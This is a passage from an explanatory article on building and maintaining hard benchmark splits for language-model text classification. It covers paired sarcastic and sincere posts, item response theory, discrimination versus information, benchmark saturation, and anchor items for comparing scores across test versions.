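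The team then pairs each sarcastic post with the sincere post closest to it in topic, length and wording. The sincere posts come from the second group, which contains 1,950 that at least one model labeled sarcastic. If none is close enough, a person edits the sarcastic post, changing only the detail that makes it ironic. "Great, the update deleted half my files" might become "Great, the update recovered half my files". The team marks edited posts to check whether models perform differently on them than on real ones.

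Five people now each label all 1,200 posts in random order. They don't see the intended label, the models' answers or which posts form a pair. At 15 seconds per label, this takes 25 hours in total. If each person independently mislabels 5% of clear posts, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.1% of them. A pair enters the split if at least four of the five people agree with the intended label on both posts. The team expects to lose up to a third of the 600 pairs at this stage, and keeps the contested posts as a separate set.

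Before it publishes the split, the team runs a pilot on a few models that it plans to compare. If they all score 99%, the posts are too easy and it has to search further. The final report might include two models like these:

| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the core split | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Recall on 400 sarcastic posts | 92% | 84% |
| False alarms on 400 sincere counterparts | 20% | 5% |
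| Pairs with both posts correct | 74% | 80% |

If the split had contained only sarcastic posts, P would have beaten Q by eight points. But P also raises four times as many false alarms on the sincere posts, and Q gets more pairs right. P may still be the better choice if a person will read every post it flags. If the team wants an automatic count of sarcastic posts, they would probably prefer Q. The team should still estimate precision from a random sample like the core split, because the sincere posts in the hard split are much easier to mistake for sarcasm than ordinary ones.

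## Choosing items by how well they separate models

Most of the methods in the previous section, including adversarial filtering, find items that models get wrong. But ranking models requires items that the better models pass and the weaker ones fail. An item that every model gets wrong is no more useful for ranking than one that every model gets right, and McNemar's test excludes both.

An item's difficulty is different from its discrimination, which is how well it separates better models from worse ones. Only 11 of the 59 models in ContentBench recognised the sarcasm in the post about mindfulness before exams, so the post was difficult. If those 11 were the best models overall, the post also discriminates well, because it separates them sharply from the rest. If they were scattered through the ranking, the post is just as difficult, but we learn almost nothing from it about which models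 are better.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates both properties from the results, together with the ability of each test-taker.

### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model, the chance that a model of ability $t$ gets an item right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(t-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%, whatever the discrimination. The value of $a$ sets how fast the chance rises from there. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if $a$ is 1 and a 95% chance if $a$ is 3.

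A program estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties and discriminations from a table of right and wrong answers. It searches for the values that make the table most probable. One such table, Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench*, covers 25 older models and 49,931 multiple-choice questions.

Item information measures how precisely an answer to the item locates a model's ability. It is large when a small change in ability changes the chance of success a lot, and small when the answer is mostly luck. The slope of the curve is $aP(1-P)$ and the variance of a single answer is $P(1-P)$, so

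$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

For an item that a model passes half the time, $P(1-P)$ is 0.25. For an item that it passes 99% of the time, $P(1-P)$ is 0.0099, about 1/25 as much. If the items have equal discrimination, a test therefore needs about 25 of the easier items to provide as much information as one item that the model passes half the time. An item with a pass rate of 0% or 100% provides no information.

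In the earlier comparison, Miller's formula required about 4,700 items to distinguish a model at 99.0% from one at 99.5%. Under the two-parameter model, if harder items with the same discrimination lowered the first model's score to 50%, the second would score 67%, and about 130 items would be enough. This assumes that the harder items measure the same ability.

### Why the hardest item may not be the most useful

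Suppose that a benchmark maker is choosing between four posts with these parameters:

| Post | $a$ | $b$ | Chance of success at $t = 1$ | Information at $t = 1$ | Information at $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise | 1.0 | −3 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Sarcasm with one clear clue | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.563 | 0.024 |
| A post that people read differently | 0.5 | 2 | 38% | 0.059 | 0.049 |
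| Sarcasm that needs specialist knowledge | 1.5 | 4 | 1% | 0.024 | 0.563 |

The specialist post is the hardest, but for models with an ability of about 1 it is barely more useful than plain praise. It would take 23 specialist posts to provide as much information as the one with the clear clue. The post that people read differently is also harder than the one with the clue, but has only a tenth of its information because of its low discrimination. A hard split made of the two hardest posts would have a total information of 0.083, compared with 0.563 for the post with the clear clue, which it would leave out.

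The specialist post is the best of the four for separating models with an ability of 4, and the post with the clue is nearly useless. A split for comparing the leading models therefore needs different items from one for comparing small models that run on a laptop.

### Applications to language models

In an early application to language benchmarks, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (*Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, 2021) fitted models of this kind to the results of 161 systems on the 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. They used the estimates to rank the systems and to find informative questions and likely labelling errors.

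Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied the theory to 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong for their time and four were deliberately weak. Their method, PSN-IRT, trains one small neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate the properties of each item. A formula combines the two into a chance of success, and training adjusts both networks until these chances fit the recorded answers. The formula adds two parameters to the model above:

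$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(t-b)}}$$

The guessing rate $c$ is the chance of success for a model with very low ability. The feasibility $d$ is the highest chance of success any model can reach, which may be below 1 if the question is unclear. PSN-IRT predicted about 80% of the held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for the best traditional way of fitting the same formula.

The items were too easy for the best models. Difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 were well above 3.0. High discrimination can be a disadvantage when items are this easy. Under the two-parameter model, a model with an ability of 3 has a 99.3% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2.5, and the item's information at that ability is 0.04. With a discrimination of 1, the chance would be 88% and the information 0.10.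 The steeper curve separates weak models from strong ones very well, but it is nearly flat at high abilities, so it does little to separate strong models from each other.

Benchmarks with higher average discrimination tended to have lower average information, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 across the 11 benchmarks. The mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K ranked first and second for discrimination but tenth and eleventh for information. The science questions in GPQA Diamond ranked last for discrimination and first for information.

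Zhou, Huang and colleagues then selected small sets of items in several ways and ranked the strong models on each set. They compared these rankings with a reference ranking from two public websites where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

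| Items used | Kendall's tau, strong models only |
|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.38 |
| 400 with the highest information | 0.71 |
| 1,000 with the highest information | 0.90 |

On the 1,000 most discriminating items, the strong models' scores were almost identical, with a variance of 0.0000. The 1,000 most informative items gave the best ranking.

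The improvement in tau from 0.24 to 0.90 is less reliable than it looks. These values are only possible with seven models, which form 21 pairs, so the number of pairs in the right order rose from 13 to 20. This is unlikely to be luck, because only 7 of the 5,040 possible orders agree with the reference on at least 20 pairs. But the researchers chose the items using answers from the same models they then ranked, so the result doesn't show that the items would rank new models well. They also estimated four properties of each item from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. And the reference ranking reflects which answers people prefer in conversation, which may differ from accuracy.

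In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) choose items separately for each model. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, updates its estimate of a model's ability during the test and uses it to select the next item, the one that is most informative at that ability. On MMLU, it used one-fiftieth as many items as standard methods and produced more valid and less variable results. Because two models may answer different items, their estimated abilities are comparable only if the item parameters are accurate.

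A different approach is to rate what each item requires, without using other models' results. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote rubrics for demands such as verbal comprehension, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. GPT-4o rates every item against the rubrics. The method derives a model's ability on each scale from how its success rate falls as the demand rises, and a separate program uses the ratings to predict whether the model will pass an item it has never seen. The 2025 preprint applied 18 rubrics to 15 models and 63 tasks.

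None of these studies focuses on text classification. The closest items are multiple-choice questions, which make up 59% of those in the PSN-IRT study. But their options change from question to question, so there is no fixed label, such as "sarcastic critique", on which a model could be consistently weak. The statistics also apply to classification, but these studies can't show how well the methods work when a model is weak on a particular label.

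### When a single scale misleads

A weak label is a problem for the two-parameter model because it has only one scale of ability. If $a$ is positive, the chance of success rises with ability, so the more able of two language models must have the better chance on every item. In the worked design at the end of the previous section, model P beat model Q on sarcastic posts by 92% to 84% but lost on their sincere counterparts by 80% to 95%, and no pair of abilities can reproduce both results.

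If many models differ in this way, the fitted scale will tend to reflect whichever kind of post dominates the data, and posts of the other kind will have a discrimination near or below zero. A benchmark maker who then drops items with low discrimination could end up with a test that no longer measures one kind of error.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues treat the single scale as a standard assumption that generally holds for language models, but the evidence is mixed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one analysis that found a single general factor behind models' scores and another that found three, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Both analyses used scores on whole benchmarks, where a strong model tends to do well on all of them. Within one task, the stronger of two models may differ from label to label. On ContentBench, for example, Llama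 3.3 70B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the core split and lost to it on the sarcastic posts. Estimating a separate ability for each label is safer, although it requires enough items with every label.

### Which models produced the estimates

In theory, an item's parameters don't depend on which language models took the test, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the scale, but only if the item response model fits and the sample is large enough. In the PSN-IRT study, the most discriminating items ranked highest because they separated four weak models from eight strong ones. The variance of the scores on the top 1,000 items was 0.18 with the weak models included, but it disappeared among the strong models.

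Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by refitting PSN-IRT on random samples of 30% to 70% of the items. The new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the test doesn't show how stable the estimates would be with a different group of models.

Demand ratings avoid this problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that they can calculate a model's profile from its own results, regardless of which other models exist. The profile depends instead on the rubrics and on GPT-4o's ratings. A rating describes only how demanding an item is, so a mislabeled item could still get a sensible rating.

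Wrong labels can make discrimination negative. Suppose a post is clearly sarcastic but its reference label is "genuine praise". Strong models recognise the sarcasm and are marked wrong, while weak models take the praise literally and are marked right. The chance of being marked right falls as ability rises, so $a$ is negative. The information formula squares $a$, so a post with a discrimination of −2 has as much information as one with +2. Anyone who selects items by information alone could fill a hard split with mislabelled posts.

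Checking for negative values is also an easy way to find such posts. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected SQuAD questions by hand and found a much higher rate of annotation errors among those with negative discrimination. But a person should check these items before deleting them, because strong models can share a real weakness, such as reading irony into sincere enthusiasm.

If no model gives an item's reference label, every model fails the item and its discrimination can't be estimated, so a person has to read the item to check for a wrong label. In one dialogue in LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a user asks what else Stanley Kubrick directed. One option names *The Shining* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which looks correct, yet all 25 models failed the item. The reference label may be wrong, but Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't show which option it counts as correct.

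Estimates can also become outdated when stronger models arrive. If a new model gets every item right, a higher ability always makes its results more probable, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Statisticians can prevent this by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely, but then the assumption largely determines the estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* had a similar problem when it fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, on 37 benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, which made the curve less suitable. Selecting items differently can't solve this, because the pool has too few items that such a model fails.

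### TASTE, a test at the floor

Some tests have the opposite problem, where even the leading models do little better than guessing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the reference labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. The paper estimates that experienced researchers would reach 77%.

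Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The reference label for each pair of proposals is the preference of one researcher who reported strong confidence in both scores and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with a colleague's preference 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgements, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further.

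For a model that guesses, the margin of error on 92 pairs is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.102$$

or about 10 percentage points. Guessing therefore gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and Fable 5 is right at the upper edge of that range. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 50% to 69%. The other 18 models that Baig and colleagues tested, the lowest of them at about 41%, were all within two standard deviations of chance.

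The best of 19 scores is also likely to be high by luck. If 19 models each decided by tossing coins, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is roughly 40 to 50%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 does more than guess, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, and Fable 5 was the only one of five models to improve in both.

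The pairs aren't independent either, because they reuse 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. If this doubled the variance, the margin of error would grow from 10 points to 14.

The newest models in the study did no better. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, for example, scored within the range expected from guessing. A score below about 40% would be unlikely to come from guessing and would probably mean that the model was making a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues found one possible cause of such a mistake. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was meant to answer, despite the researchers' instructions not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

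It is too early to conclude that models lack research judgement. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search.

TASTE also shows why a 50% score doesn't always mean high information. In the two-parameter model, an item that a model passes half the time is the most informative kind. But with two options, a model that knows nothing also passes half the time. If we set the guessing rate $c$ to 0.5 and the feasibility to 1, the information becomes

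$$I = a^2\,\frac{(P-c)^2(1-P)}{(1-c)^2\,P}$$

This is zero at $P = 0.5$. At Fable 5's score of 60%, it is $0.027a^2$, about a ninth of what the two-parameter formula gives. It peaks at $0.09a^2$, when the model is right about 81% of the time. To rank today's models, TASTE therefore needs easier pairs, such as a sound proposal against one with an obvious flaw.

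## How long hard splits stay useful

Hard splits become less useful as models improve, some much faster than others. Five low-cost models matched every label in ContentBench's hard split in its first round of tests. On Adversarial NLI, which dates from 2019, the best model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 still averaged 77.9%. TASTE needs easier pairs to rank today's models, but those pairs may be too easy for later models.

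### Classification tests and their successors

GLUE, the collection of nine language tasks from 2018, mostly tests classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Models passed its human score after about a year. In 2019, researchers released SuperGLUE, which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six new ones. At its launch, the best system scored about 18 points below people. By January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa had passed the human score, 90.3 to 89.8.

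A more recent pair of tests covers reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model is right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. In October 2024, seven months after RewardBench's release, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training.

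*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 items. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

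The new format would lower scores even if the questions were no harder. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above any one wrong answer with probability $p$. If the three comparisons were independent, it would get all of them right with probability $p^3$. But they share the same right answer, so the model tends to get them right together, and the true probability should be somewhat higher. The cube is therefore a rough estimate of the lowest score the format alone would produce. The table applies this estimate to results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which tested the same models on both versions.

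| Skywork model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | First score cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2% | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 89.6% |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8% | 86.5% | 93.5% |

The format could explain nearly all of the smallest model's 24-point drop. It explains at most about four of the 11 points the best model lost, so the new questions must have been harder for that model or the scoring stricter.

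RewardBench 2 has wider gaps between models and gives them more room to improve, but it separates the top two models in the table less reliably than the test it replaced. They are 1.4 points apart on the old test and 2.4 on the new one. If we treat each score as a simple average over items, those gaps are about 3.2 and 2.1 standard errors. The second figure is lower because the new test has fewer items and because scores around 85% vary more by chance than scores around 97%.

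The second version may still be the more valid test. Scores on the two versions were closely related for reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

Some parts of RewardBench 2 were close to saturation from the start. The leading model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 98.4% on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and 96.7% on Safety. It scored 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, which has prompts such as "Answer without the letter u". By June 2026, a new method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) had reached 81.9% on that part, while a Skywork model in the same comparison scored 64.1%.

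The overall score shows less sign of progress. The best result in a September 2026 comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) is 78.2%, below the 86.5% that Skywork reached in July 2025. But the comparison covers mostly older models, so it is weak evidence that progress has stopped.

A test can also keep separating models after the differences stop mattering to some users. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the results correlated strongly with RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). But when they used reward models to train a language model, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, provided they suited the model being trained.

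### Two cases from question answering

Scores on question-answering tests have also risen quickly, but these tests are only an analogy for text classification, since most have no fixed set of labels. Models also improved on them through longer reasoning, more specialist knowledge and web search, which may help much less with deciding whether a post is sarcastic.

BIG-Bench Hard dates from 2022. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers chose the benchmark's 23 tasks from a larger collection because no language model had beaten the average human rater on them. In one task, Snarks, the model must pick which of two sentences is sarcastic. By early 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the tasks. Researchers then built BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each task with a harder one that requires a similar skill. The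 best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on it, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%.

Gemma 4 31B, a freely downloadable Google model, now leads LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard with 74.4%. The leaderboard covers only nine models, so the leading commercial models may well score higher. The size of the increase over the original scores is uncertain because those scores are harmonic means over the tasks, and LLM Stats may be using an ordinary average. A model that scored 90% on 22 tasks and 10% on the 23rd would have an ordinary average of 86.5% but a harmonic mean of 66.8%.

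Akhtar and colleagues say the original BIG-Bench Hard remains unsaturated despite years of use. This is hard to reconcile with near-perfect scores on many of its tasks in early 2025. A likely explanation is that the leaderboard was outdated, a problem they acknowledge in their data. Suppose a leaderboard lists one recent model at 96% and four older ones, the weakest at 88%. With about 6,500 items, the saturation index would be 0.03, in the "low" bin. If developers then added four other recent models, all at 96%, the index would rise to 1, although the test hadn't changed. BIG-Bench Hard is probably close to saturated for choosing between current models.

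*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, intended to be the last broad, closed-ended academic benchmark. Its makers kept questions that the leading models of the time had failed. The table shows the best score in the original paper, two results from AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and one that Anthropic published with its newest model.

| Date | Model | Score |
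|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best in the original paper | 8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, with tools | 64.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% |

Some of the increase comes from tools such as web search, so not all of these scores are directly comparable. Still, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models gained 30 points on the test in one year, and that some tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

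In September 2026, the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.2%. The refined set is therefore no harder for the best model than the original, but its answers should be more reliable. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the original answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were probably wrong. We would expect a high share of wrong answers in a test that selects questions models fail.

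HLE-Diamond can still separate some of the leading models. Fable 5.2 is eight points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 72.2%. That lead is about four standard errors on 1,000 questions. The 0.9-point gap between Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon is far too small to rank them.

### Ways to extend a test's life

It makes more sense to check a hard split's scores on a schedule and replace items only when they no longer separate the models of interest. Replacing the split every year would be simpler, but it would have been too slow for ContentBench's hard split, which couldn't rank the top models when it was first used, and would have discarded Adversarial NLI while it was still difficult.

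Benchmark makers can also add new items continuously. This limits memorisation, but scores still rise as models improve if the new items are only as difficult as the old ones. LiveBench stagnated despite regular updates, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that also adds items, Akhtar and colleagues found the top five models only 3.9 points apart. To keep the test difficult, the new items have to be harder for current models, as on Dynabench, where people try to write items that the best available models get wrong.

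Akhtar and colleagues also suggest rotating hidden subsets. A benchmark maker could write 2,000 posts, keep them all private, test models on 500 of them, and publish those 500 when moving to the next subset. Researchers could then inspect the old posts while the new ones stayed private. Akhtar and colleagues had only four private benchmarks in their data, so how much secrecy helps is unclear. Rotation would protect only against leaks, so a model that really learned to recognise sarcasm would still do well on every subset.

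Rotation can also make comparisons less precise. If two models that score around 85% label different sets of 500 posts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.3 points. If they label the same posts, it is about 1.6 points by Wang's rule of thumb. So the benchmark maker should rerun the earlier models that people still want to compare whenever the subset changes.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers set rules in advance for revising or retiring a test once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable on it. That condition isn't enough by itself, because a test could meet it when models have merely stagnated, and a small test might meet it on the day of its release.

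A benchmark maker could stop using a hard split to rank the leading models once the best five each make at most five errors, counted after people have checked the disputed labels. No model can significantly beat one with five errors in the exact McNemar test. ContentBench's hard split met this condition from the start, while Adversarial NLI is far from meeting it.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's index, which combines nine tests, five of them private. Another 14 tests are on a "legacy" list, which includes MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the original Humanity's Last Exam. Four of the nine current tests are newer or refined versions of tests on that list. The list also includes Terminal-Bench Hard, so hard splits can be retired too.

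A test can move to the legacy list well before scores reach the ceiling. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam is about 74%, and HLE-Diamond probably replaced it because of doubtful answers in the original. One of the current tests, the hard subset of CritPt v2, has only 40 of the full set's 70 problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of up to eight points, so the subset can detect only large differences between models. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, but this doesn't make up for having so few problems.

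### Comparing scores across versions

When a benchmark maker changes the items, old and new scores are no longer on the same scale. Among the models in the table above, 86% on RewardBench 2 is a better result than 93% on the first version. Researchers can also make scores incomparable by changing how they use an existing version. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 item with four answers into three separate comparisons, which raises the score for guessing from 25% back to 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out one of the six domains and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop its method. Both choices may suit the study, but the scores shouldn't be ranked together with results from the standard test.

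Educational tests usually solve this by keeping some items, called anchor items, in every version. Suppose a team replaces 300 of the 400 posts in its hard split and keeps 100. Last year's model scored 92% on the old version, and this year's scores 85% on the new one. But on the 100 anchors, last year's model gets 80 right and this year's gets 90. The new model is probably better, and the overall score fell because the new posts are harder.

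The number of anchors limits how sure the team can be. If the new model gets 14 anchors right that the old one missed, and misses 4 that the old one got right, the exact p-value is 0.03. With 50 anchors and counts of 7 and 2, it would be 0.18.

Item response theory can use anchors to put all the items on one scale. A program that fits such a model typically sets zero at the average ability of the models in its data. When researchers fit it again with stronger models, the zero moves up, so the same anchors appear easier. If the units are the same, the correction is

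$$t_{\text{old scale}} = t_{\text{new scale}} + (\bar b_{\text{old}} - \bar b_{\text{new}})$$

where $t$ is a model's ability and $\bar b$ is the average difficulty of the anchors in each fit. If that average falls from 1.0 to −0.2, the researchers add 1.2 to every new ability.

Anchors need to cover all the labels and a range of difficulties, because an anchor that every model gets right can't show whether the new models are better. Anchors also stay in use longer than other items, so they have more chances to leak. If the new models have memorised the anchors, the team will overestimate both the models' ability and the difficulty of the new items. An anchor that becomes much easier while the others barely change may have leaked, and the team should leave it out of the calculation.

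There are two other ways to compare scores across versions. If the new version is a subset of the old one, as HLE-Diamond is, anyone who kept a model's individual answers can recalculate its score on the remaining questions, provided they haven't been edited. Researchers can also run the same models on both versions, as in the Skywork comparison. This works well with downloadable models, but a company may withdraw a commercial model before the new version exists.

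### When a saturated test is still worth running

A test that can't show which leading model is better may still show that a system has become worse. This is useful whenever a team changes its prompt, moves to a cheaper model or receives an update from its provider. If the current system makes five errors on 500 posts, a new version can correct at most those five, but it could get many of the other 495 wrong.

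Suppose an update fixes two of the five errors and adds 12 new ones, so the score drops from 99% to 97%. If the update had made no real difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would be unlikely (exact p = 0.013). The team should then check which labels the new errors fall under, because 12 errors spread over five labels are less worrying than 12 missed sarcastic posts. Classifying 500 short posts with OpenAI's service costs about 1.5 cents, so the team can afford to repeat the check after every change.

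The first RewardBench is still useful for finding weaknesses. The method in *Support Vector Rubrics* beat the Skywork model by 17.8 points on Precise Instruction Following, a newer, harder skill in RewardBench 2. On the first RewardBench's Safety questions, it scored 82.8%, while Skywork scored 95.7%. The Precise Instruction Following result alone would not have shown this weakness. Researchers still use the first RewardBench, for example in *RightDiff* (November 2026).

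These checks work only if the labels are right and the models haven't memorised them. A model that has trained on the 500 posts could keep scoring 99% on them while it gets worse on new ones. The team can guard against this by keeping some of the posts private and occasionally adding recent ones from the texts it has to classify. It should also keep running its hard split, because easy posts may not reveal a drop in accuracy that affects only difficult sarcasm.
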